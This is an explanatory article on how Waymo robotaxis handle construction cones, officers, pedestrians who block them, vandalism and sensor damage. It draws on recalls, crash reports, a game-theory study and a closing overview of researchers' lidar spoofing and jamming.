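NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists Waymo's two possible explanations for the earlier failures. The cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't specify which explanation applied to which car.

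A car can detect the cones and still fail to recognize the zone. It only has to detect an object in its path to stop for a cone directly ahead, but to recognize a closed lane, it has to work out that a series of separate objects forms a line it must not cross, even though there is plenty of room between the cones.

US guidance for road crews allows cones along a straight stretch of road to stand up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit. On a 65 mph freeway that is 130 feet, or about 40 meters, and a car is less than 5 meters long. If the planner treats each cone only as an obstacle, the car can drive between two of them without coming near either. In Denver the cones stood around a stationary car, so treating them as obstacles was enough to keep it from moving.

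Higher speed makes the judgment harder. A car that brakes gently, at 3 meters per second squared, needs a distance of v² / (2 × 3) to stop, where v is its speed in meters per second. That is about 21 meters at 25 mph and about 140 meters at 65 mph. At the widest spacing, only three or four cones would fit in 140 meters. From that distance, a cone 0.7 meters tall appears a little over half as tall as the full moon. The software has to infer from a few of these cones that the lane is closed while the car still has room to stop gently. Road crews also put up warning signs for this reason, but the Phoenix cars drove past the signs there.

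The other cause is in the planner. A car might recognize the closure and enter it anyway because something else looks more dangerous. Waymo's description doesn't specify the other hazards, but one might be a truck moving toward the robotaxi just where a lane ends. Braking hard could cause a rear-end crash, while the closed lane is empty. If the planner treats the truck as an immediate danger and the cones as a rule about where to drive, it can select the closed lane as the safest choice. That may be right for a second or two if no workers are there, but the recall also covers cars that kept driving at speed inside the zone.

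In that case the car would have missed a necessary stop because it was avoiding the truck. Making it more cautious in general might not help, since it would also try harder to avoid the truck. The planner needs a more accurate estimate of how dangerous a closed lane can be, since there may be workers, parked machinery and perhaps no road surface farther along.

Stopping is also riskier on a freeway than on a city street. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymos in two of the three fatal collisions involving the company's cars. One Waymo was in standstill traffic and the other was slowing to turn into a parking lot, so neither was stopping unnecessarily. But the collisions show that a slow or stationary car can be hit from behind, which gives a company good reason to make its software less likely to stop where traffic is fast. That change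 can also cause a car to drive past the first cones of a real closure.

### Trading one error for the other

A December 2025 recall suggests that a fix for unneeded stops can also make cars drive on when they should wait. Waymos that had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping for one, sometimes set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes this defect and, immediately afterward, mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. The order of the two statements suggests that one of these features may have made the cars set off too early, although this is an inference.

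The car that tried to get around the highway patrol may have made a similar error. Passing a slow vehicle is usually sensible, since a robotaxi that never did so would get stuck behind delivery vans. But during a traffic break, the patrol vehicle drives slowly to hold back the traffic behind it.

Adjusting the threshold for stopping can't remove both errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet comes across cones 10,000 times. In 100 cases the cones close the road ahead, and in the other 9,900 the car could safely drive on.

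| Software | Missed stops at 100 real closures | Unneeded stops in 9,900 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1 | 990 |
| Bold | 10 | 99 |
| Timid, with better perception | 1 | 99 |

The timid and bold versions have the same information and differ only in how much doubt makes them stop. The bold version makes 891 fewer unneeded stops but misses nine more needed ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, as in the earlier stop-or-go calculation. Only the third version reduces one kind of error without increasing the other, because its perception is better at telling a real closure from a harmless cone.

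Slowing down can help when more time or a closer view would settle the doubt, as it would for the car between two boxes. But it doesn't make a dangerous road safe. A slow car can still drive into deep water in a flooded lane, which was the subject of the May 2026 recall.

Better perception also helps less against someone trying to fool the car. A cone that has rolled off a truck looks different from a lane closure, and software can learn the difference. But the man in Denver used real cones, and he could have arranged them just as a road crew would. If he had, software that drove through his cones based on their appearance would also drive through a crew's. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as the man taking the cones out of a Corolla and then throwing eggs. A remote worker watching the video would understand this at once, but a planner that receives only a list of objects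 and positions might have no way to represent it.

Real roadworks can trap a robotaxi too. In August 2026, before the Denver service opened, a Waymo on a test drive got stuck in bus-lane construction on Colfax Avenue and took a while to get out, according to City Cast Denver's *Is Waymo Watching You?* (2026). A planner that accepted more risk might have left sooner, but might also have driven into the works.

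Waymo now faces official pressure over both errors. Austin's leaders complained that its cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March, according to SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026). Los Angeles officials reportedly support a bill that would penalize robotaxis for blocking traffic. Such a penalty would make unneeded stops more expensive and give Waymo a reason to make its cars less cautious, while California's freeway ban gives it a reason to make them more cautious, at least around cones.

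## People who stand in front of the car

A person at the front bumper holds a robotaxi in place more securely than any cone. The software overestimates the danger of driving on when there is a cone on a clear road, but a person in the same spot really could get hurt, so the car is right to stop. Better perception would only increase the software's confidence that the car should wait. Griffith reported in The New York Times in March 2026 that self-driving cars stop if somebody is close by, and that people use this to harass and threaten the passengers.

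A person can hold the car in place because it can't move sideways. The planner has to find a path that keeps the car clear of the person and of anywhere they might step next. Even with the wheels fully turned, an ordinary car has to roll forward more than a meter before its nose clears someone standing at the middle of the bumper, so it would hit them first. If the person stands far enough away for the car to steer around them, they can block it again with a single sidestep.

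### Six minutes in San Francisco

In January 2026, Doug Fulop, a tech worker, was riding home in a Waymo with two other passengers. A man crossed the street in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. He also tried the locked doors, so getting out to run seemed more dangerous than staying. Fulop thought the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting one window instead of switching between them.

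The riders called 911 and Waymo's support line. Waymo said it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the riders would be OK with the doors locked. They couldn't drive off themselves, because the software doesn't let a rider take over from the driver's seat. The attack lasted about six minutes. By the end, bystanders were cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough from the car for it to drive away. The police arrived shortly afterward.

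Griffith reviewed a police report that supported Fulop's account. A Waymo spokesperson, Katherine Barna, said that support staff had stayed on the phone with the riders, and called the attack a "rare occurrence".

A longer attack happened in May 2026 but wasn't reported until July. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) summarizes a San Francisco Chronicle story about Sherman Watson, who was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo when two vandals attacked it late at night in the Marina district. For about ten minutes he couldn't sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windshield in front of him. Barmann doesn't explain why the car didn't move. People standing close to it would be enough to stop it, but damage could also have done so.

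Other riders still preferred robotaxis after such encounters. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, told Griffith that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, apparently in May 2025, and forced it to stop. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open the car, but left after about five minutes. He felt safe inside and was glad that the car's cameras were recording. He said a human driver might have panicked, made things worse or told him to hand over his wallet. Amina Green, a San Francisco writer, filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and harassed her in 2024. She felt "like a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where some drivers had watched YouTube at the wheel or made her uncomfortable.

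Fulop compared the robotaxi with a driver who would have left at once, while Green compared it with a driver who might himself be the problem. Both comparisons are fair. Locked doors and cameras protect a rider well against thieves who want a quick robbery, but less well against someone who is angry at the car and willing to break it.

### Why the pedestrian stops waiting

Game theory helps explain why the man who attacked Fulop's car could stand in front of it with little fear. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats encounters between pedestrians and self-driving cars at crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian weighs the time saved by crossing now against the chance of injury or death, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.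 The driver also wants to go first but has much less to lose in a collision.

The payoffs below are illustrative numbers, not Millard-Ball's own.

| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian −10,000; driver −1,000 | Pedestrian +1; driver 0 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0; driver +1 | Pedestrian −1; driver −1 |

A pedestrian who expects the car to drive on does better to wait (0 against −10,000), and a driver who expects the pedestrian to step out does better to yield (0 against −1,000). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which one side goes, the other waits, and neither would gain by switching alone. On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way (Millard-Ball, 2016, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*). The pedestrian can't rule out that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone.

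Let q be the chance that a car fails to yield to someone who steps out. A pedestrian who waits gets 0, because the car drives past. Stepping out is the better choice if

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10,000 > 0, which is the same as q < 1 / 10,001.

Suppose human drivers fail to yield once in 1,000 times. Stepping out is then worth about −9 on average, so the pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi fails once in a million times, stepping out is worth about +0.99. If it always yields (q = 0), there is no risk of collision, and the pedestrian compares +1 for stepping out with 0 for waiting. Pedestrians wait for human drivers partly because those drivers sometimes fail to yield, and a car that always yields lacks that advantage.

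Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity. For the passenger, he wrote, it would be like driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He saw a possible benefit, since cities could respond by designing streets for people on foot, but they could also respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement.

His argument depends on the car having room to brake, and robotaxis can still hit people. The Straits Times reported that a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes the paper's caveat that pedestrians may keep waiting if they can't tell which cars drive themselves, though Waymos are easy to recognize by the sensors on their roofs.

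Millard-Ball's pedestrian gets the +1 for crossing the street and is gone in a few seconds. But an attacker who wants to frighten the riders gains more the longer the car stays stopped, so he has no reason to step aside.

### Punishing a bully

A car that always gives way might still discourage bullying if it could make the bully pay the next time they met. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this idea with an online driving game. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a policy first and the other picks the best reply to it. Cooper and colleagues had the car choose the policy that was best for itself while holding the human's payoff down to a cap:

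maximize V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_human(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

Here π is the car's policy, M(π) is the human's best reply, each V is a player's average payoff, and θ is the cap on punishment. Without the cap, the car would do best by always going first. If the car cared only about hurting the human, it would block the road forever.

The researchers recruited 55 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each drove a simulated car toward a one-lane bridge 20 times while a self-driving car approached from the other end. Whichever car started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross, so they could earn more by pushing in front.

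For 18 of the participants, the self-driving car was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. For the other 37, the car honked when a human bullied it, then retaliated in the next round by driving onto the bridge first and crawling across. This held the human up for about 18 seconds and cut the reward to 2 cents at most. If the human then respected the right of way, the car went back to normal.

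About 15 percent of participants in both groups never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 who faced the cautious car did it again, but 14 of the 31 who faced the punishing car stopped after the first time. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0016). The other 17 who faced the punishing car bullied it again, though most of that group stopped after a few rounds. Only 32 percent of the people with the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73 percent of those with the punishing car, which suggests that many of the first group knew they were taking advantage.

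This is good evidence that people exploit a car once they learn that it will yield, but weaker evidence that punishment would work on real streets. The participants drove cars in a game where nobody could get hurt and only cents were at stake, and they met the same opponent 20 times in a row. A robotaxi may never meet the same stranger twice, and tracking offenders across a fleet would require identifying them by face or license plate. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of the honking from that of the blocking, and that the way such a policy would interact with a real car's safety features still needs to be studied.

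A more basic problem is that the only penalty the car can impose is delay. Delay hurts a driver who wants to cross a bridge, but a man who is trying to keep a robotaxi from moving would welcome it. Any other penalty would have to come from the police and the courts, and the car's cameras deter him only if he expects someone to use the recording. In Watson's case, a penalty looked unlikely. Barmann writes that the police classified the attack as malicious mischief and couldn't seek a warrant for the car's video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Watson also asked Waymo for the footage, and the company refused because he had no proper legal justification.

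### Creeping, reversing, a button or a remote driver

Fulop wants Waymo to change its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens riders. SFist asked whether that would mean the car should try to get away even if it might hit the attacker or a pedestrian.

Human drivers get through a crowd by creeping forward, which addresses a known weakness of cautious robots. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot" problem. A robot that predicts each person's movements separately has to allow for more possible positions the further ahead it looks. In a dense crowd, those positions soon cover all the space in front of the robot, so it judges every path unsafe and stops where a person would have walked through. Predicting each individual more accurately doesn't solve this, because a tight crowd may have no gap until somebody makes one. People get through because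 others adjust to them, so Trautman and Krause argued that a robot should account for how people will respond to its movements.

This can help only with people who are willing to make room. Software that correctly predicted an attacker's behavior would predict that he would stay. At 1 mph, with half a second to react and gentle braking, a car needs about 25 centimeters to stop, so it would have to halt just short of him or push him. He can count on it to halt, so the car always loses this game of chicken.

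Reversing is more promising because it takes the car away from a person in front. But it needs a clear road behind, which a car in a line of traffic doesn't have, and it wouldn't have helped Sorman-Nilsson, who had men all around him. An attacker could also follow, since 5 mph is jogging speed. Waymo's reply to Fulop seems to rule out reversing as well, because staff refused to direct the car away with someone nearby.

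An emergency button that only called for help would have added little for Fulop, who reached both 911 and Waymo by phone. One that sounded the horn would have let Watson do so, which he had no way to do. A button that made the car move would be much riskier, because the decision would be left to a frightened passenger who may be in the back seat and unable to see the ground in front of the hood. A drunk or malicious passenger could also use it to drive the car at people.

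Remote driving would let someone calmer decide. Waymo's remote staff can already direct a car to a new position. After the Santa Monica collision with the child, who reported minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. The refusal in January therefore looks like a policy, not a technical limit. Still, steering around a moving attacker is harder than sending a car to the curb. If the video arrives a quarter of a second late, a person walking at normal speed is about 35 centimeters from where the screen shows them. The attacker can also cover the cameras. In 2024 a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi while passengers were inside.

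Each remedy carries different risks depending on who is near the car:

| Remedy | A child | An officer | Someone who has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping forward | May not understand that they should step back | The car disobeys an order to stop | The car may roll onto them if perception has lost track of them |
| Reversing away | Another child may be behind the car | May look like an attempt to flee | The car may drag them if they are partly underneath |
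| Rider's button that moves the car | The rider may not see a small child | The rider may mistake a plainclothes officer for an attacker | The rider may not realize that anyone has fallen |
| Remote driving | May run into the path during the video delay | Staff may miss a signal given outside the camera's view | Cameras may not show the space under the car |

The strongest reason for Waymo's caution is that a moving car could injure someone who has fallen. The Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 was also moving out of the way, and its software had lost track of her.

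A narrower exception would be easier to defend. The car could back away only if the road behind was clear, its sensors had detected everyone nearby, and a remote worker had confirmed the attack on video. If the check took 30 seconds, riders in a six-minute attack would still avoid most of the danger, provided the car had somewhere to go.

### An officer out of sight

Any such exception requires the software to work out why a person is standing in front of the car. This is difficult even when the person wears a uniform, as the May 8, 2026 crash that led to Waymo's hand-signal recall shows. A Waymo that had stopped for an officer set off again once cross traffic hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection seemed clear, but another vehicle emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to the description of recall 26E087000 in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

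A crash report published by NHTSA probably describes the same collision, though it omits the exact day. According to the report, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m. One of the officers had directed a passenger car into the intersection from the side, and the Waymo was moving at 8 mph when they collided. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed. The other driver had good reason to expect the Waymo to stay where it was, since both cars were supposed to follow the officers' directions instead of the usual rules.

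The perception system lists what the sensors detect around the car, but the sensors could not keep detecting the officer's command. The software had to store the command after the officer disappeared from view, and it also needs a way to decide when the command has expired. If it drops the command too soon, the car drives into cross traffic, as it did in May. If it waits for the same officer to reappear and wave the car on, the car may stay at the line long after the officer has left. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and completed it on November 6, The Straits Times and TecnoAndroid reported. The company linked only the May collision to the fault, according to Tiền Phong.

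Obeying an officer can also be risky. According to another NHTSA crash report, a Waymo with a green light in Los Angeles in January 2026 began to slow for a uniformed officer who was standing partly in the road and directing traffic. The Waymo and an SUV then collided. The report doesn't establish who was at fault.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if someone directing traffic who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A uniform is useful evidence, but a passerby helping after a crash may not have one, and an impostor can wear one. Gestures are ambiguous too, since a man raising his hand in front of the car might be an officer holding back traffic, an attacker, or someone protecting a friend who has fallen in the road. Software that let the car drive away from the attacker would have to distinguish him from the other two, often within seconds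 and at night. Waymo currently avoids this problem by making the car wait for all three.

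## Damage to sensors, tires and vehicles

A robotaxi that waits for a person standing in front of it also gives that person time to damage it. The worse the damage, the less it depends on how the car perceives the street. Dirt on a camera causes problems for the software, but someone can attack the car with a knife or a firework simply because it stays where it is.

### Covered and dirty sensors

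Mud, dirt or insects on a sensor's protective window can create a blind spot or weaken the signal. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists this fault for every type of sensor. A weakened signal can be harder to notice than a blind spot because the sensor still works at close range.

Dirt affects a lidar twice, since each laser pulse passes through it on the way out and again on the way back. If the dirt lets 70 percent of the light through, the share that returns is

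0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49,

or about half the normal amount. The light that comes back from a large surface also weakens with the square of the distance, so the lidar's range for that surface falls to √0.49, or 70 percent of normal. A wall that it could only just detect at 100 meters now has to be within 70. (The numbers are illustrative.) Dark materials reflect little laser light in the first place, so a pedestrian in a black coat may vanish from the data while a white van at the same distance remains.

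A lidar can detect dirt on its cover from reflections that return too early, as in the patent application by Shotan and colleagues. A camera can't use this method because it sends out no light, and at night a covered lens and an unlit alley both produce a nearly black image. *Low-light camera occlusion detection* (Cardei and Craddock, 2021) describes a Waymo method that uses the readings of the camera's red, green and blue pixels to determine whether something is covering it.

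The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a neural network, ClearSightNet, to mark unreliable parts of a camera image. It distinguishes areas blocked by something opaque from areas where visibility is only reduced. This is useful because a bus may still be recognizable in a blurred area but not in a blocked one. The rest of the software can then rely less on the affected areas and still use the rest of the image.

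The patent *Surface fouling detection* describes a sensor cover with a built-in test for dirt and water. A laser sends light along a thin layer on the cover, and a detector measures the light that arrives. Dirt or water on the surface distorts the light, so the system can detect the fouling without relying on the sensor's view of the street. It can then clean the cover or allow for poorer data.

When a sensor gets dirty, Waymo's cars first try to clean it. Besides wipers and air puffs, Waymo uses water-repellent films and shapes the airflow around the sensors, and its newer cars have heating elements for ice. This lets a car keep serving riders "without needing to pull over", according to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The phrase suggests that a car pulls over if its sensors stay dirty, but Waymo hasn't published how much of its view a car can lose before it stops.

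If cleaning fails, the car has to rely on its other sensors. The short-range lidars on the sixth-generation cars overlap the cameras' field of view, so a car with one covered camera can still locate a cyclist beside it. But lidar can't tell whether a traffic light is red, so the effect of a covered camera depends on where it points and what the car has to do next. The sixth generation also has less than half as many cameras as the previous generation. Each has to capture more than twice as much of the view on average, so covering one may hide more of the street than it used to.

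A blocked view can also limit where the car can safely stop. If it can't check for cyclists on the curb side, stopping in the lane may be safer than pulling over.

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four incidents involving Waymos in the South of Market neighborhood. On July 4 he allegedly dived onto a car's hood and placed a cone on its sensor dome, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). The case doesn't show how a Waymo responds to a covered dome, because a man on the hood is enough to keep the car from moving.

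### Broken roof sensors

Prosecutors also accused the same man of damaging the top sensor and a windshield wiper of a Waymo on July 29. Less than half an hour earlier, he had allegedly damaged the tires and a mirror of another Waymo nearby.

A similar attack in East Hollywood, Los Angeles, was caught on video in July 2026. A shirtless man climbed onto a Waymo at a busy intersection at about 1:35 p.m. and pulled pieces off the roof lidar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026). The windshield appeared to be shattered. The newspaper said the attack happened on Sunday, but MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) said Saturday, which would be July 11. The Los Angeles Times described cars driving around the Waymo, while International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing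 Waymo, Halting Traffic* described a complete standstill. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the car.

The roof unit is a main source of range data. Without it, a fifth-generation car still has four lidars around its sides, which Waymo designed to detect nearby objects (Waymo, 2020). They also sit lower than the roof unit, and a lidar's height affects its coverage. *Can you see me now?* (2024) compared simulated lidars on the front grille and at the top of the windshield. Other traffic blocked the grille lidar more often, and its coverage thinned quickly with distance because many of its beams soon hit the ground.

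Short range is a bigger problem at an intersection than on an empty street. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining lidars are reliable to 20 meters. A car traveling at about 21 mph can stop within that distance if it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, so it could drive slowly along a quiet street. But if it needs five seconds to cross an intersection and other cars approach at 35 mph, it has to detect them about 78 meters away. The cameras and radar might detect them at that range, but the lidar couldn't check their distance measurements. A company could reasonably let such a car drive slowly to the curb but not finish a ride.

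Waymo says the microphones that detect sirens on its sixth-generation cars sit around the central roof dome. An attack that breaks the dome could leave the car obstructing the street and also less able to detect an approaching ambulance.

A sensor that still works after a blow can be more troublesome than one that fails outright. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists loose mountings as a fault that can tilt a sensor. An undetected one-degree tilt in a lidar shifts the measured height of everything 50 meters away by about 0.9 meters, so flat road could look like a low wall. A cracked housing can also let in water that later short-circuits the sensor. The software can catch some of these errors by comparing the sensors with each other, but there is good reason to stop the car after an attack and have a person inspect it.

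A shattered windshield probably affects a Waymo's view much less than a Tesla's, because most of a Waymo's sensors are on the outside, whereas Tesla's main forward cameras look through the glass. The danger is to people inside. Prosecutors say that on August 11, 2025, the man charged in San Francisco stomped about five times on the windshield of a Waymo with a passenger in it, then jumped on the windshield with both feet and caved it in.

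### Slashed tires

A punctured tire can disable a robotaxi even when its perception and planning software is working correctly, because the car can't steer or brake normally on a flat. A human taxi driver would be stuck too. The absence of a driver matters more before the attack, because a person with a knife can walk up to a waiting robotaxi without worrying that someone will get out or drive off.

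In the largest case, 20 Waymo cars had their tires slashed between June 24 and June 26, 2024, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Makes Arrest in Serial Vandalism Case Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). That was 8 percent of the fleet if it was still about the size of Waymo's 2023 permit for 250 cars. Waymo told KQED that some of the cars had passengers on board. The coning campaign stopped about ten cars on the night it stopped the most, and a technician could free one within minutes, but a car with slashed tires needs new ones before it can carry anyone.

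Police linked the slashings to a suspect and an overdue rental car. On June 26 they found the car with a 36-year-old inside. The suspect then allegedly slashed the tires of the rental car and of the tow truck that had come to collect it, then vandalized five occupied vehicles along the Embarcadero, the city's waterfront road. If that account is right, having a driver on board did not protect those five vehicles.

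Accounts differ on how many Waymos were attacked. Police arrested the suspect over three of the attacks, then again on July 3 over another 17, matching the total of 20 that Waymo reported. The San Francisco District Attorney (2024) filed 17 counts of vandalism, each for damage of more than $400. Waymo's civil suit covered at least 19 cars.

### Fire

On the evening of February 10, 2024, 10 to 15 people surrounded a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*. Waymo said the crowd broke a window and threw a firework inside, which set the car on fire. The car had no riders, and the company told Fortune (2024) that it had no reports of injuries.

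The car could only wait because there were people on all sides. Locked doors gave some protection to the riders who stayed inside while a man punched the windows, but a burning cabin would have forced any passenger in this car out into the crowd.

A car fire can also endanger people nearby. Waymo's Jaguars are electric, with a large lithium-ion battery under the floor. If one battery cell gets hot enough, its materials break down and release flammable gas and more heat. That can heat the next cell until it fails too, a chain reaction called thermal runaway. Smothering the flames doesn't stop the reaction, so firefighters may need a great deal of water to cool the battery, and it can catch fire again hours or days later. The smoke can contain toxic gases such as hydrogen fluoride. A fire that starts in the cabin doesn't always reach the battery, but firefighters have to allow for the possibility.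 After the Chinatown fire, Mayor London Breed warned in a City of San Francisco statement that a fire there could explode and spread between tightly packed buildings.

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against federal immigration raids, a group smashed the windows of a row of parked Waymos, slashed their tires, sprayed slogans on them and set them on fire, according to de Guzman and Sutherland (2025), who cited the Los Angeles Times. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that at least six of its cars had been damaged, and fire destroyed some of the vehicles. These cars were already parked, so the fact that Waymos stop for people may have played no part. Better software could at most have kept them away from the protest.

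### What the damage costs

Waymo's civil suits give the clearest repair figures. In July 2024 it sued the person accused of the tire slashings for $21,898.76 in compensation, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. That is about $1,150 for each of 19 cars.

Waymo also sued a Tesla driver from Oakland for $45,795 over one damaged car. Waymo claimed that he ran a stop sign, deliberately drove into the back of a robotaxi and rammed it again as it tried to pull over, according to *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* (Dodds, 2024). In a post on X, the driver blamed the robotaxi for the crash. Waymo called the post defamatory and wanted it removed. The company said 352 people had viewed it.

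Waymo sought around $271,000 in total, most of it in punitive damages. It asked for about $66,000 in punitive damages over the tires and $137,000 over the ramming, each roughly three times the compensation it sought for the same incident. A court could have awarded much less or nothing.

The only available estimate of the cost of a destroyed car is weak. Hoodline (2025), a local news site that uses AI to help produce its stories, valued a Waymo at $150,000 to $200,000 and credited the figure to SFist. At that price, one burned car costs as much as slashed tires on 130 to 170 cars. If the Los Angeles fires had destroyed all six damaged cars, the loss would have been about $1 million. Waymo doesn't publish a price for a replacement roof unit, which would also need to be aligned with the car's other sensors.

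Waymo also loses fares while a damaged car is off the road. It doesn't report how long repairs take, but its mileage allows a rough estimate of the daily loss. From April to June 2026 the fleet drove about 557,000 miles a day, or around 140 miles for each of the 3,871 cars in the June recall. If riders were on board for 75 of those miles and paid an illustrative $3 a mile, a missing car would cost $225 a day in fares. After about five days, the lost fares would match the cost of the tires. The true loss is smaller whenever another Waymo picks up the same rider.

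### Charges without reported verdicts

None of the criminal cases has a publicly reported verdict, and neither do Waymo's lawsuits.

| Case | Accusation or claim | Last step reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chinatown fire, February 2024 | Arson by a 14-year-old boy | Prosecutors filed charges, by April 2024 |
| Tire slashings, June 2024 | 17 counts of vandalism | Not-guilty plea, July 2024 |
| Waymo's two civil suits, July 2024 | About $271,000 in all | Pending, July 2024 |
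| South of Market, July–August 2025 | Four counts of vandalism | Charges, with arraignment due on August 14, 2025 |
| Los Angeles protests, June 2025 | No reported prosecution over the Waymos | None |
| East Hollywood, July 2026 | Suspicion of vandalism | Arrest |

Prosecutors and newspapers announce arrests more readily than they report a plea deal or a dismissal a year later, and courts usually keep juvenile cases confidential, so a missing verdict doesn't mean that a case collapsed.

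The Chinatown investigation may have involved more than one suspect. Slashdot's *San Francisco Police Make Arrest In Waymo Chinatown Arson Case* reposted a report that police had arrested a man on February 27, 2024, in connection with several vehicle fires, including the Waymo fire. In April, police said they had identified the 14-year-old and found evidence in his home, according to Local News Matters (2024). That report mentioned no other arrests, and it is unclear what happened to the man.

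In the tire case, a judge agreed to keep the defendant in custody as a possible risk to the public. The public defender said the defendant was "in need of help and not jail" and accused prosecutors of punishing poor people on behalf of corporations. Waymo separately asked for a restraining order, but a court refused it for reasons Futurism called unclear.

The 2025 charges cover four incidents, with three counts of vandalism above $400 and one below. The lesser count is probably for the cone on the dome, since that does less damage than breaking a windshield, but this is an inference. California law let prosecutors take earlier vandalism convictions into account for that count. They also alleged that the man committed all four acts while on release in other felony cases, one involving damage to a Waymo.

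### Whether cameras deter attackers

A Waymo films people who approach it from almost any direction. That should deter vandals if they believe the recording will lead to a penalty and care about the penalty when they act. In several known cases, one of these conditions did not hold.

Neither the man charged in 2025 nor the man in East Hollywood seems to have been trying to avoid notice. The first man had, if the allegation is true, already faced a felony case over a Waymo, so he had reason to know that attacking one could bring the police. The second climbed onto the car in the early afternoon, in front of other drivers. In Denver, a man came back about 30 times to trap Waymos and throw eggs at them, although the cars had cameras on every side.

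Crowds also weaken the threat of punishment. At least 10 people surrounded the car in Chinatown, but the reports describe only charges against one boy and the arrest of one man. Most of the crowd apparently faced no consequences, and someone at the edge of a crowd can reasonably expect to avoid punishment too. At a large protest, masks and smoke make identification harder.

Even a clear recording may not identify the person in it. In a case that didn't involve an attack on the car, a burglar broke into a yoga studio in San Francisco in January 2026 and left in a Waymo. The police still had no suspect six months later, according to TechSpot's *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (2026). Investigators also need the company's help to get video. When two vandals shattered a robotaxi's windshield in the Marina district, the passenger couldn't get the recording.

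Repeat offenders are poor evidence that cameras never deter attacks, because people who notice the cameras and walk away don't appear in police reports. Measuring the effect would require comparing attacks on robotaxis with attacks on similar cars without obvious cameras, while allowing for how often people have the chance to attack each. No company or city seems to have published such a comparison. Cameras probably do more to deter someone acting alone who worries about being caught than someone in a crisis or in a crowd.

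There is better evidence that recordings help police end a series of attacks. In the tire case, prosecutors said the cars' cameras had recorded each incident they charged, and police made their first arrest on the day the company reported the slashings. By then, 20 cars needed new tires. The suspect was free again from June 28 to July 3, and nobody has publicly alleged further slashings in those days.

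## Sensor attacks shown by researchers

A vandal has to reach a robotaxi to break its sensors, but security researchers have shown that an attacker can also interfere with them from the roadside, by aiming light at them or by leaving a specially made object or sign where a car will pass. Attacks with light often involve spoofing, or feeding a sensor false signals so that it detects things that aren't there or misses real ones. The researchers ran their main experiments on private roads, on consumer cars, in simulation or on open-source software, not on robotaxis in service.

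### Lasers aimed at a lidar

Light travels 0.3 meters in a nanosecond, and a lidar's pulse has to go out and back, so

distance in meters = 0.15 × delay in nanoseconds.

A lidar pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds indicates an object 20 meters away. But the lidar can mistake light from another laser for a reflection of its own pulse. If false pulses arrive at the right moment in many neighboring directions, the lidar data will show a nonexistent wall 20 meters ahead.

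An attacker can hide a real object by flooding the lidar's receiver with rapid pulses, so that almost every measurement picks up a false return. The measured distances become random, and a pedestrian's outline breaks up into scattered points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the resulting data as close to pure noise, with no structure left that software could use to recover the scene.

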